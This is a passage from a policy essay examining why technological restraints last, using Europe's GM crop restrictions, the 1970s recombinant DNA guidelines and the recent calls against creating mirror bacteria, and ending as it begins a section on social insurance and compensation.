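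The recombinant DNA guidelines test whether trust also matters when governments relax restraint, because officials loosened them soon after adopting them. This should have been possible only if the public, or at least its elected representatives, trusted the scientists who reported that the danger was smaller than they had feared. Evidence that trust was already high before the guidelines would support the view that trust makes policy work, while evidence that it grew as laboratories avoided accidents would support the view that good policy earns trust.

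The ozone phase-out should have needed little public trust if consumers barely noticed its cost, but much more if they saw prices rise. General trust in government should explain little about the halt in nuclear testing, because ordinary voters bear no visible cost and do not judge the technical risk. It would matter more whether presidents and members of Congress trust the weapons laboratories, whose scientists must assure them that the warheads still work.

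## European restrictions on genetically modified crops

Genetically modified (GM) crops carry genetic changes made in a laboratory, usually to let the plant survive a weedkiller or produce its own insecticide. Farmers worldwide planted 4 million acres of them in 1996 and more than 100 million in 2000, when GM varieties made up over half of the American soybean crop, according to *More than a Food Fight* in Issues in Science and Technology. The European Union stopped approving new ones in 1998. Approvals resumed in 2004, but European farmers still grow very few. Distrust may have kept the restriction in place after regulators called the crops safe, or the restriction may have lasted because it cost Europeans little.

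### From approvals to a halt

Under a 1990 directive, a company that wanted to market a GM organism applied to one member state. If other states objected, the decision went to a vote in which larger countries had more weight. Eighteen organisms had won approval by 1998, among them MON810, an insect-resistant maize from the American company Monsanto.

In March 1996 the British government admitted that BSE, or mad cow disease, had probably spread to people, after ministers had insisted for years that beef was safe. BSE had nothing to do with genetic engineering, but *Regulating 'Frankenfoods'*, in The Wilson Quarterly, describes work by Moore, a public policy scholar who traces much of Europe's resistance to GM crops to a loss of confidence in science that grew out of unrelated events. American GM soybeans began arriving in European ports later in 1996, mixed with ordinary ones, so shoppers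 could not easily avoid them.

Supermarkets acted against GM food before governments did. The environmental group Friends of the Earth campaigned against GM food in shops, and in March 1999 Marks & Spencer became the first British supermarket to ban GM ingredients. Sainsbury, Safeway and Tesco soon followed, according to *Exploring the GMO narrative through labeling*. After that, a farmer would have struggled to sell a GM food crop in Britain, whatever the law allowed.

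In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing GM products. Together they held 30 of the 87 votes in the EU Council, where 26 were enough to block a decision. This created a de facto moratorium, although the approval procedure remained law. In 2003 the EU adopted the rules they wanted, which require a label on food if more than 0.9% of any ingredient is GM. The European Commission, the EU's executive, ended the moratorium in May 2004 by approving a GM sweetcorn for import.

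### The trade ruling and the national opt-outs

The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the EU's halt on GM approvals at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. The WTO panel ruled in 2006 that the EU had caused "undue delay" in its approval procedures, and that nine bans by six member states lacked a proper risk assessment. It did not rule on whether GM food was safe. The EU had already resumed approvals, so it could formally comply without persuading any government to let farmers plant the crops.

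From then on, the European Commission regularly approved imports of GM products, mostly for animal feed, but almost never approved planting. The decisions fell to the Commission because member states rarely reached a weighted majority for or against a product. The German company BASF waited more than a decade for permission to grow Amflora, a potato with starch altered for industrial use. It received permission in 2010, but two years later it stopped selling the potato in Europe and moved its plant biotechnology headquarters to North Carolina. Monsanto withdrew most of its pending applications for planting in 2013. Firms that leave have less reason to lobby against a restriction, which can make it easier to keep.

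Official reassurance did little to overcome governments' opposition. For example, the American company Pioneer applied in 2001 to have its insect-resistant maize 1507 planted in the EU. The European Food Safety Authority, which assesses such products for the EU, gave favourable opinions, but in February 2014, 19 of the 28 governments still opposed the maize. Their votes fell short of the weighted majority needed to reject it, but it was never grown commercially in Europe.

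A 2015 directive let each EU country ban the planting of an EU-approved GM crop for reasons other than safety, such as land use, farm policy or local economic effects. Within months, 17 member states and parts of two others had opted out of GM planting. General trust in government seems to have had little to do with which countries did so. Among high-trust countries, Denmark opted out but Sweden and Finland did not. Among low-trust countries, Greece and Italy opted out but Spain and Romania did not. This fits the previous section's prediction that a restriction with few visible costs would last about as well in low-trust countries as in high-trust ones.

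### Switzerland, where the ban had to be renewed

Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium on GM farming in November 2005, against the advice of their government and parliament. Switzerland is a useful check on the EU case because its moratorium would have lapsed without action by parliament, whereas an EU government that wanted no GM crops could simply withhold its vote. Parliament has extended it five times, most recently in June 2025, to the end of 2030. According to *Marketing of genetically modified organisms*, a page from the government's biosafety advisers (SECB), the moratorium covers commercial growing but not field trials or the sale of GM food and feed. Switzerland has authorised one GM soya and three GM maize varieties for sale.

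In 2009 the Swiss government asked for the first extension of the moratorium to allow time for scientific work (Swiss Federal Council, *GMO-free agriculture*, 2009). The main national research programme on the subject reported in 2012 that it had found no particular danger to health or the environment from GM plants, but that they offered Swiss farming only modest economic gains. Parliament extended the moratorium anyway. The safety finding should have weakened the case for an extension if safety had been the only concern, but the modest gains gave farmers little reason to object.

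The latest extension met little opposition. The lower house approved it by 153 votes to 42, Swissinfo reports, and the upper house passed it with no votes against and two abstentions. The original proposal ran only to 2027, but the government wanted more time to draft a law on newer breeding methods. Peter Hegglin, a member of the upper house, had argued in an earlier debate that "trust is a precious commodity" and that selling Swiss food as GM-free was working, according to *Extension of the moratorium on genetic engineering*, published by the campaign site Wild beim Wild.

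The Swiss regularly rank among the people who trust their government most, so a long restriction doesn't require distrust of the state. Support for the moratorium also doesn't mean that voters want something stricter. Campaigners for a tougher constitutional rule failed to get their initiative to a vote in 2026. They allege that at least 5,000 signatures went missing in an official recount, according to Swissinfo's *Initiative against GMOs files complaint over 'missing signatures'* (2026).

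### What the surveys say about trust

*Worlds apart?* (Gaskell, Bauer and colleagues, 1999) compared surveys from 1996–97 with press coverage and policymaking in the years before, to explain why Americans seemed untroubled by a technology that caused Europeans so many difficulties. One difference it found was that Americans had more trust in their regulators. *The "Trust Gap" Hypothesis* (Priest, Bonfadelli and Rusanen, 2003) tested a rival explanation, ignorance, using the 1999 Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, and a parallel American telephone survey in 2000. Knowledge and education were only weakly related to support for biotechnology. Differences in trust better explained the gap between Europe and America, especially differences in how much more people trusted some parties to the dispute than others.

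Trust can also make people less willing to accept a technology. *Is biotechnology (more) acceptable when it enables a reduction in phytosanitary treatments?* cites studies in which trust in scientists, public authorities or manufacturers made people more willing to accept GM food, while trust in environmental groups made them less willing. Europeans who rejected GM food often trusted other groups rather than the regulator.

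The most common demand was for proof of safety. Hellemans reports in *Consumer Fear Cancels European GM Research* that some 86% of about 16,000 people in the older member states said GM food should be introduced only if it was proven safe, as did 79% of 12,247 people in a later survey of 13 countries that included the EU's ten newest members. A regulator they trusted might have met that condition. Most governments voted against maize 1507 even though it had received favourable safety opinions.

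Europeans were more favourable to biotechnology as a whole than to GM food. In the 2010 Eurobarometer, 53% expected biotechnology and genetic engineering to improve life over the next twenty years and 20% expected them to make it worse, according to *Public Acceptance of Plant Biotechnology and GM Crops*. Yet only 23% thought the development of GM food should be encouraged. A likely reason is that the first GM crops helped farmers and seed companies but gave shoppers no noticeable benefit. In *GM foods and the misperception of risk perception* (2004), Gaskell and colleagues argued that many Europeans were sceptical more because they saw no benefit than because they feared a danger. If so, better safety assessments would have persuaded few of them.

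In Britain, public trust in the people who manage the risks of biotechnology recovered before the EU restrictions ended. James and Marks (2006) used Eurobarometer data to test whether the BSE crisis had "irreparably damaged" relations between the public and food safety bodies, as *Exploring the GMO narrative through labeling* puts it. They found that trust fell between 1996 and 1999 but rebounded sharply by 2002. The EU halt lasted two more years, and the block on planting continued long after that. Britain was not one of the five countries behind the halt, so its recovery may be weak evidence of opinion in France or Greece.

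*Public perception of plant gene technologies worldwide* reports reluctance towards GM food of 86% in 1999, 66% in 2010 and 60% in 2019. The survey questions were not all the same, so the size of the fall is unreliable. Even if reluctance did fall, a majority was still reluctant in 2019.

### Why American distrust did not have the same effect

Americans later became more wary of GM food. In 2015 only 37% of the public thought it was safe, compared with 88% of scientists (Wolt and Wolf 2018, *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops*). American rules still stayed permissive. Under the White House's 1986 policy, officials had to show that regulation was warranted, and under a 1992 update they were to act only on risks that were "real and significant rather than hypothetical or remote". Opponents could delay a crop in court, as they did with weedkiller-resistant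 alfalfa from 2007 to 2011, but the government eventually deregulated the alfalfa fully.

If officials did nothing, a crop therefore usually stayed on the market in the United States but stayed off it in Europe. A European minister who distrusted a crop, or whose voters did, had only to vote no or abstain.

The political scientist David Vogel attributes Europe's restrictions on GM crops to politics. *The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States*, his paper for a Council on Foreign Relations workshop, links the difference over GM food to recent changes in how Europeans argued about risk. His later book, *The Politics of Precaution* (2012), extends the argument to many other risks. American health and environmental rules were generally stricter than European ones until about 1990, after which European rules became stricter. Vogel explains the switch by public alarm after regulatory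 failures, the sympathies of officials in power and how much scientific proof the law required before a government could act. Because Europeans were not always more cautious than Americans, a fixed difference in national character is a poor explanation for the GM halt.

### Was the restriction cheap at home?

Economists have also argued that the restriction lasted because powerful Europeans lost little by it or even gained. Zilberman, Graff and Hochman (2015), in *The Political Economy of Biotechnology*, hold that the rules reflect the conflicting interests and political power of different groups. Graff, Hochman and Zilberman argued in 2009 that Europe's chemical companies sold many of the pesticides that GM crops would replace, and had less to gain from the new seeds than their American rivals. This would explain why the industry did not fight the halt as hard as Olson's theory of small,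 organised groups predicts. This explanation fits the early years better than the later ones, since BASF spent over a decade trying to get a GM potato approved.

Farmers had mixed interests too. Kym Anderson and Lee Ann Jackson, who modelled trade in GM crops in the early 2000s, argued that the technology suited the large farms of North and South America best. If everyone adopted it, prices would fall and European farmers would be at a greater disadvantage. A European ban on growing GM crops that also kept out imports could therefore leave them better off. Their argument is weakened by the fact that the EU did not keep out all GM imports. European livestock farmers buy roughly 30 million tonnes of soy products a year, most of it GM, and meat, milk and eggs from animals raised on GM feed need no label. The exemption suited those farmers, who would otherwise have strongly opposed the restriction.

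Bernauer and Meins (2003) gave the public a larger role. They argued that campaigners in Europe exploited public outrage and split the producers, because food companies and supermarkets feared for their brands and stopped defending the technology. American producers stayed largely united. Their account combines the two explanations, since shoppers' distrust changed what was profitable for retailers, and the retailers' retreat left seed companies without allies. It also fits the sequence in Britain, where supermarkets acted within months of a surge in public concern.

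Farm subsidies probably softened farmers' losses from the restrictions. The EU pays farmers more than 50 billion euros a year, most of it by area since the mid-2000s, so a farmer who forgoes a higher-yielding seed keeps the payment. In Switzerland public support makes up about half of farm receipts, among the highest shares anywhere. Subsidies did not make farmers indifferent, however. Spanish growers receive them too, and still planted MON810 on a large scale because the corn borer, a caterpillar, damages their maize. The payments were not designed to compensate for the GM restrictions, and no study separates their effect from the fact that many European farmers had little use for the available GM crops.

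### The size of the loss

The most cited estimates of the value of GM crops come from a pooled analysis of 147 studies. *Exploring Factors Affecting the Acceptance of Genetically Edited Food* reports that the analysis found average increases of 22% in yields and 68% in farmers' profits. These averages do not measure what Europe gave up, because they cover many countries and crops, and the gains were larger in poorer countries, where farmers had fewer other ways to control pests.

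Park and colleagues (2011) estimated that European farm margins would rise by between 443 and 929 million euros a year if farmers planted GM maize, cotton, soya, oilseed rape and sugar beet wherever these met a need or brought a benefit. That is roughly 1 to 2% of what the EU spends on farmers, and the higher figure is less than 2 euros for each of about 500 million people. The estimate leaves out any fall in food prices, which would make the loss from the restrictions larger, and any trouble farmers would have had finding buyers, which would make it smaller.

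Under the earlier model, these numbers mean that the restriction needed little public belief that the crops were dangerous. Even if farmers' losses counted politically for twice as much as other people's, a government would gain by keeping the ban as long as the average European valued it at more than about 4 euros a year.

### Costs that fell on people abroad

Part of the cost of Europe's restrictions fell on foreigners, who had no vote there. According to the Wilson Quarterly, about a third of America's 46 billion dollars of food exports came from GM seed in the early 2000s, although only some of those exports went to Europe. RAND's *Perceptions of Food That Are an Ocean Apart* (2004) explains that Monsanto dropped its GM spring wheat in May 2004 because many American and Canadian farmers feared they could not sell it in Europe and Japan. Resistance from European shoppers thus helped keep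 the crop from being planted in North America.

The effect of European restrictions on Africa is harder to determine. In 2002 Zambia refused GM maize as food aid while nearly three million people faced hunger, partly out of concern for safety and partly for fear of losing export markets in Europe. Wesseler and colleagues (2017) estimated that Kenya could have saved between 440 and 4,000 lives if it had adopted insect-resistant maize in 2006, as planners had expected. The range is wide because the number depends on how many farmers would have used the seed and how much extra food would have reached hungry households. The estimate also does not separate Europe's influence on the delay from other causes.

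Anderson and Jackson (2005) modelled how Europe's restrictions affected sub-Saharan Africa through trade. In their model, the region's countries stood to gain a great deal from GM crops, and Europe's import barriers reduced the gain only slightly. African governments that banned the crops to protect their sales to Europe lost much more than they saved. If the model is right, Europe did more harm by its example and the fears it encouraged than by refusing to buy. In either case, the losses fell on African countries and so put no pressure on European ministers.

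### What held the restriction in place

Distrust after BSE best explains how the halt began, but it explains less well why the restriction lasted. Trust in Britain recovered within a few years, and the Swiss kept a ban under a government they trusted. The low cost at home and the voting rules better explain why the restriction lasted. Livestock farmers got their feed, retailers were happy to sell GM-free food, and a proposal to plant a crop failed unless a large majority of governments supported it. The moratorium also lasted in Switzerland, which had the low cost but not the voting rules, and this suggests that cost mattered more than procedure.

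Distrust still made the restriction hard to revise. Sceptics discounted the word of the regulators and companies who could certify that a crop was safe, so each favourable opinion changed few votes. Labels reinforced the problem. They met a fair demand for choice, but they also gave supermarkets that had promised GM-free shelves a reason not to stock GM food, so most Europeans never got used to eating it.

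### A new law for newer techniques

The pressure to revise the GM rules came from new genomic techniques, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR. These can change a plant's DNA at a chosen point or add a gene from a plant it could breed with. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that plants from the newer editing methods fell under the GM rules. The European Commission proposed separate rules in 2023, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopted them on 17 June 2026. The law, Regulation 2026/1388, entered into force on 16 July 2026 but applies only from 17 July 2028. Until then the old GM rules cover these plants, and the Commission has yet to adopt the detailed measures needed to implement the law.

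The law divides the plants into two categories, according to the European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026). Category 1 is for plants with a limited number of changes that ordinary breeding could also have produced. These plants are exempt from most of the GM rules, but their seed bags must carry a label and the plants must be listed in a public database. Plants that tolerate weedkillers or make a known insecticide cannot qualify for category 1. All other plants are in category 2, which keeps the risk assessment, the labels and each country's right to ban planting. Organic farmers may not use plants from either category.

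Thirty European farming and food organisations welcomed the law, according to ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026), so the producers whom Bernauer and Meins found divided around 2000 now largely agreed. Opponents complained that Parliament had failed to protect farmers, consumers and breeders (EUbusiness, *New GMOs*, 2026). The public may not have moved as far as the producers. In an earlier survey by Lusk and Rozan, 77% of Americans but only 37.5% of the French accepted moving a gene within the same plant species.

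Lawmakers passed the reform without asking anyone to change their mind about the older GM crops, because they exempted plants that resemble ordinary ones and excluded from the exemption the two traits that had defined the first generation. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026), in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, count these exclusions, the organic ban and the lack of a similar route for farm animals among the reform's remaining limits. Even so, the change took eight years from the court's ruling. A company that wants to plant a maize like 1507 in Europe still faces the rules that stopped that crop in 2014, and any country that objects to an approval can still opt out.

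## The recombinant DNA moratorium and guidelines

Scientists make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from different organisms with enzymes and joining the pieces. They can put it into a bacterium, which copies it as it multiplies and may gain new abilities. In 1974 some of the scientists developing this technique asked colleagues worldwide to stop certain experiments, and from 1976 American researchers with federal grants worked under strict safety rules. Officials began relaxing the rules in 1979, when most experts thought the danger was smaller than they had feared. European governments later heard similar reassurance about GM crops, but most still refused to let farmers plant new ones.

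### A pause that scientists chose

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was among the first to join DNA from different sources, including a monkey virus that can cause tumours. A colleague, Robert Pollack, worried that the combined DNA might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium common in laboratories and the human gut. Berg had no plan to put it there, but he held off further work because he could not be sure his staff were safe.

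Other researchers moved faster, and in June 1973, at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids in New Hampshire, Herbert Boyer described how researchers had joined two plasmids (small rings of DNA that bacteria copy), each carrying resistance to a different antibiotic. Graduate students at the meeting asked its chairs to alert the US National Academy of Sciences, which asked Berg for advice.

Berg's group replied in July 1974 with an open letter. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) sets out its terms. The letter asked scientists everywhere to defer experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would put DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses into DNA that could infect bacteria. An international conference would then decide how to proceed.

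Everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. It was easy to respect because it left most research alone and was expected to be temporary. Some Europeans were still suspicious. Charles Weissmann, who directed a molecular biology institute in Zürich, recalled a colleague's complaint that the Americans had collected the first interesting results and were now using a moratorium to keep others out.

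The conference met in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the California coast. About 150 scientists attended, nearly a third of them from outside the United States, along with several lawyers and 16 journalists. The scientists mostly discussed how, rather than whether, to resume the research. They agreed, though not unanimously, to replace the moratorium with precautions that were stricter for experiments suspected of being more dangerous.

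### Rules backed by grants

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, turned these principles into guidelines and issued them on 23 June 1976. Its director, Donald Fredrickson, issued them before completing an environmental review, although this exposed the agency to a lawsuit. He explains in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the voluntary agreements made at Asilomar little more than a year earlier were losing their hold on scientists, and that several communities were threatening to regulate or prohibit the research themselves.

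The guidelines gave each type of experiment a level of physical containment, from P1 to P4. P1 meant ordinary good laboratory practice, and P2 added a few precautions, such as avoiding fine sprays. A P3 laboratory had lower air pressure than its surroundings, so that air flowed in. P4 required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on leaving, like work with the most dangerous known germs. A separate scale, from EK1 to EK3, specified how weak the bacteria had to be. At EK2, only about one in 100 million was expected to survive outside the laboratory.

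The guidelines were not law, but the NIH could withhold grants from anyone who broke them. In 1980 Martin Cline, of the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA without authorisation to treat two patients with an inherited blood disease. The NIH's penalties affected his existing grants and his ability to win new ones over the next three years.

Detecting violations was harder. *Red Tape and DNA*, a 1978 article by Chira in the Harvard Crimson, describes the case of Charles Thomas, a Harvard researcher accused of doing experiments that needed a more secure laboratory than his. Nobody reported the matter until a local citizen complained to the NIH. Official reports later concluded that Thomas had essentially followed the guidelines but had not obtained NIH approval for the experiments.

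Private firms had no NIH grants to lose, but *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) reports that they complied voluntarily.

### Twelve bills and no law

Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills to regulate the research between 1976 and 1979, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. The bills before the House and Senate in 1978 would have extended the NIH guidelines to private laboratories. Legislators disagreed over whether federal rules should override stricter local ones. Harvard, whose scientists were already subject to local rules, lobbied hard for an override. It and two other universities formed a group called Friends of DNA, which hired a lobbyist. Senator Edward Kennedy defended the right of towns to set stricter rules.

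Most scientists paid little attention to Congress until February 1977, when the NIH invited their leaders to read the heavy penalties in the proposed legislation. An acrimonious public forum two weeks later alarmed those who were still indifferent. Fredrickson recalls that scientists and their organisations then appealed strongly to Congress, and that legislators' enthusiasm for legislation cooled during 1977 and 1978. This fits Olson's theory, since universities and scientific societies were already organised, unlike the people who might have benefited from a law. Congress passed no law, so private firms remained legally free to proceed.

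### How officials relaxed the rules

Within six months of issuing the guidelines, the NIH needed to revise them. Fredrickson admits that the molecular biologists who wrote them had consulted too few experts on infection, who would have known how unlikely the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was to cause an epidemic. But the guidelines contained no procedure for changing them, and they stayed almost unchanged for two and a half years. In 1977, Friends of the Earth sued to stop all the research, and another plaintiff sued to block an experiment designed to measure its risks. The second suit failed in 1978.

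Competition from abroad added to the pressure. French authorities approved an experiment with virus DNA in a P3 laboratory, although American rules required P4 for such work. The European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), an association of leading scientists, argued that the American rules were too strict, and its representative said so again at an NIH hearing in December 1977. The following month, virologists from both sides of the Atlantic met at Ascot in England and concluded that copying virus DNA in bacteria was no more dangerous than handling the virus itself.

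The NIH adopted most of their recommendations in guidelines that took effect on 2 January 1979. These exempted many experiments, lowered the containment required for others and set out how officials could make further changes. The committee that advised the NIH on the rules also gained more members from outside science. By the early 1980s the NIH was relaxing the rules rapidly. Some organisers of Asilomar proposed abolishing the committee and making the guidelines voluntary, but Fredrickson kept the committee, partly to reassure the public.

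Jonathan King, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), complained in 1978 that the NIH was weakening the guidelines "without any scientific criteria whatsoever". He exaggerated, because the virologists at Ascot had given reasons, but some of the experimental evidence arrived late. EMBO's test of how well virus DNA could infect mouse cells when joined to bacterial DNA was complete only by 1980. None of the combinations was as infectious as the virus DNA alone. The first relaxation relied partly on the judgement of experts who wanted to use the technique, and later evidence supported them.

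### A city makes its own rules

The most serious local challenge came from Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) reconstructs it from city and company records. In early 1976 Harvard planned a P3 laboratory in an old building and advertised a public meeting about the renovation in a newspaper's classified section, without mentioning recombinant DNA. Several Harvard biologists objected to the laboratory on safety grounds. In June a local paper ran a cover story about the laboratory, and a secretary passed it to the mayor, Alfred Vellucci.

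Vellucci had built a following by confronting the universities, and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking. He also represented people who lived close to factories, and he suspected that his father had died of a disease caught at work. At the hearings he asked why Harvard wanted to do such experiments in one of the country's most densely populated cities. The scientists thought mainly about risks inside a laboratory or to humanity as a whole, while Vellucci treated the issue as a local health hazard, like dirty sewers, which cities had long had the power to control.

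That summer the city council imposed a three-month moratorium on recombinant DNA work, which it later extended by four months. It also appointed the Cambridge Experimental Review Board, whose members included clerical workers, doctors, a former mayor and neighbourhood leaders. The board worked as a kind of citizens' court in which the research had to be proven safe for the city "beyond all reasonable doubt".

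In its January 1977 report, the board declined to judge the philosophical questions about genetic engineering. It recommended letting the research proceed under the NIH guidelines, with additional restrictions and health monitoring for laboratory staff. The council accepted the recommendation in February and ended the moratorium. Its ordinance banned P4 work and created a city biohazards committee to oversee the committees that the NIH required inside universities.

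Many scientists resented the rules. David Baltimore, an MIT virologist and Nobel laureate, complained to the university that the city forbade work that the NIH allowed. Harvard biologists had to borrow laboratory space at MIT or farther away until their own P3 laboratory was ready. In the spring of 1977, researchers in California made a discovery that members of a Harvard laboratory said they could have pursued without the restrictions.

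### Why firms came to want local rules

In 1978 a new ordinance accidentally repealed the city's recombinant DNA rules, and the city's biohazards committee was running out of members. The biotechnology company Biogen discovered the repeal in 1980 while choosing a site for its American laboratory. It chose to work with the city to revive and update the rules rather than keep quiet.

Scheffler explains this by the cost of uncertainty. Biogen wanted to be close to Harvard and MIT, and its managers noted that Cambridge had already been through its dispute over the research, while surrounding towns had not. The company accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees, but resisted an annual review of its permit because it would have let the city close a site that had cost millions. The council passed the revised ordinance in April 1981 with an annual inspection instead. Like the firms in the earlier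 model, Biogen cared more about knowing how long the rules would last than about how strict they were.

Another firm, the Genetics Institute, learned this by trying to open in towns without rules. It wanted to open in neighbouring Somerville, where 200 residents came to a meeting and officials considered prohibiting the research. It then opened in Boston after a long dispute with residents, but the site had no room for manufacturing, and in 1982 the company moved to Cambridge. Later, banks and landlords asked Cambridge to confirm that it had approved a firm before lending or leasing to that firm. From 2009 the state's biotechnology association rated towns from bronze to platinum, and the clearest way to earn platinum was to copy the Cambridge ordinance. By 2024 ninety communities in the Boston area had adopted their own rules.

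The finding has limits, since firms in California often moved to towns with lenient rules or none, and Biogen would probably have accepted many restrictions to be near the universities. In a 1990 survey, two-thirds of companies still worried that local rules would be an obstacle. By then the rules mostly specified how work should be done, so they had become ordinary safety regulation rather than restraint. They outlasted the original fear partly because regulated companies found them useful.

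Vellucci changed his mind too, though he didn't admit it publicly at first. The head of the Genetics Institute recalled that in 1982 the mayor privately warned him to expect harsh treatment at the hearing but said he wanted the company in Cambridge for its jobs and taxes. East Cambridge had lost much of its manufacturing, and the city had cleared land there for a NASA headquarters that was never built. When Biogen applied to expand that year, no residents came to object.

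### Britain's different arrangement

Britain included more outside participation in its national system from the start. Its Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group, formed after an official report in 1976, judged experiments case by case. The group included scientists, members of the public, and representatives of other laboratory staff, which gave trade unions a voice in work their members carried out. British rules required stricter physical containment than the American ones and emphasized staff training more, but were less detailed about weakened bacteria.

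The British approach was also easier to revise. Fredrickson compares it to common law, which develops through individual decisions, whereas the Americans wrote a detailed code and then struggled to change it. But LeRoy Walters, an ethicist at Georgetown University, notes that several industrialised countries relaxed their oversight at roughly the same time. Giving workers a seat therefore did not noticeably prolong restraint in Britain. It also did not guarantee influence abroad, since the organisers of the Ascot meeting, which helped to decide what counted as safe, did not officially invite the British group.

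### Did self-regulation earn trust or avoid a law?

Walters, who served three terms on the NIH's advisory committee, argues in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that scientists gained public confidence by raising doubts before anyone was harmed. He contrasts this with public reassurances about blood supplies early in the AIDS epidemic and about beef during the BSE crisis. The National Library of Medicine likewise credits the scientists' caution with easing public concern. No recombinant DNA experiment has accidentally caused an epidemic.

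Critics thought the arrangement protected scientists from outside control. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff warned that an agency could not both fund the research and regulate it without a conflict of interest. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, wrote to the Asilomar participants that such decisions required public participation. Fredrickson wanted to avoid an inflexible law, but he also held public hearings and published thousands of pages of records. He at first doubted that lay members could follow the science, but later supported including them because it reduced the political tension.

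The Cambridge board could have recommended a ban but chose to allow the work with extra safeguards, which gives some reason to think that fuller participation would not have ended the research. Trust seems to have grown as laboratories avoided accidents and admitted outsiders, but even in the 1980s, Cambridge firefighters refused to enter Biogen's building when an alarm went off by mistake, because they feared what was inside. The effect of trust is also difficult to separate from that of promised jobs, which may have silenced some of Biogen's opponents.

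### Was the restraint costly enough to count?

Walters estimated in 2000 that Asilomar and the NIH's committee had set recombinant DNA research back by "2 or 3 years at the most". He had helped to run the system and thought it prudent, so he had some reason to judge the delay lightly. His estimate also covers the whole field, so it doesn't show what individual scientists and laboratories lost. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard chemist and a founder of Biogen, took important experiments to a British government laboratory because he feared delays in Cambridge. EMBO's sister laboratory in Heidelberg built a high-containment facility that soon became unnecessary.

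The moratorium lasted only about seven months, but the guidelines faced more pressure. They survived the change of president from Gerald Ford to Jimmy Carter in 1977, but the NIH relaxed them about a year after European laboratories began doing experiments that were still prohibited in the United States. Experts were lowering their estimates of the danger at the same time, so nobody can tell whether Americans would have kept the rules despite foreign competition if the danger had still looked serious.

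### The call not to build mirror bacteria

Biologists now face a similar decision about mirror life, which would be made of mirror images of the molecules in all known organisms. The amino acids in living things, for instance, are almost all "left-handed", and a mirror bacterium would use right-handed ones. Immune systems, antibiotics and the viruses that attack bacteria might not work against it. In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries argued in the journal *Science* that nobody should create such organisms unless there was compelling evidence that they would not be exceptionally dangerous. Some of them had worked towards mirror life before deciding against it, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*.

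Scientists have so far heeded the call not to make mirror organisms. BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026) reported in July that no research group was known to be trying. Glickstein's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026), published by the research organisation RAND in November, confirms that nobody has made one and suggests that scientists might be able to in 10 to 30 years. But holding back has required little sacrifice. The World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) identifies few foreseeable benefits beyond satisfying curiosity, because chemists could make useful mirror molecules without mirror bacteria. Another RAND study, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues' *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026), warns that some scientists may try anyway because they doubt the danger or think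 they can control it.

As with recombinant DNA, much of the restraint depends on funding. Two funders of science, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, have ruled out grants for attempts to make mirror organisms, ECOticias reports, and UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a global moratorium. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed that scientists and funders first make voluntary commitments to prepare for stronger government action. Governments can also cut off research without waiting for scientists to agree. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for areas of biology that the government considers too dangerous.

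Kalra and colleagues go further than most advocates of restraint. They ask the United States to promise not to develop mirror life even if it suspects that others are doing so, and to work with China from the start. The unilateral promise makes sense if a mirror organism would endanger the country that made it as much as any other. A country would be much more tempted to develop a weapon it could control.

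Scientists will find it harder to learn whether they are being too cautious about mirror organisms than they did with recombinant DNA in the 1970s. Researchers gained confidence in recombinant DNA by doing contained experiments and watching for harm, but Kalra and colleagues argue that even the first mirror organism might be impossible to contain. Researchers can still test individual mirror molecules against immune systems and antibiotics. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, thinks the fears are overstated. He notes that short chains of mirror amino acids have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies, and that several common antibiotics should work against mirror cells.

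The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* calls for an international forum to set "red lines" well before mirror life becomes feasible. Scientists already disagree about where to draw them. Many regard a mirror ribosome, the structure that would assemble a mirror cell's proteins, as the most important step to watch, but it could also make drug ingredients more cheaply. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, would prefer that nobody build one, but could accept it if researchers never put it into a living organism or a synthetic cell.

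## Social insurance and compensation for those who lose

Hardly anyone loses income when scientists refrain from making mirror bacteria, but closing a mine or banning a chemical puts people out of work, and they have reason to fight the policy as long as they think they can reverse it. In the earlier model, compensating the losers for part of their loss helps a restraint survive if they are organised. But a safety net may also make a restraint less likely to be adopted, because workers who would be secure without their jobs have less reason to resist a technology that threatens them.

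### Three kinds of protection

Social insurance pays people regardless of what caused their loss. A miner gets the same unemployment benefit whether the mine closed because of a law, a cheaper foreign rival or a flood, so nobody has to prove that a policy was to blame. A later government can't easily cut off the losers from one policy without cutting off everyone else. However, benefits usually replace only part of a wage, and they pay nothing to the mine's owners or to the shops where the miners spent their money.

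Targeted compensation can reach those owners and shops. It ranges from redundancy payments for workers to the Multilateral Fund, which helps poorer countries give up chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Officials have to decide who counts as a loser, and the losers have to believe that later governments will keep paying.

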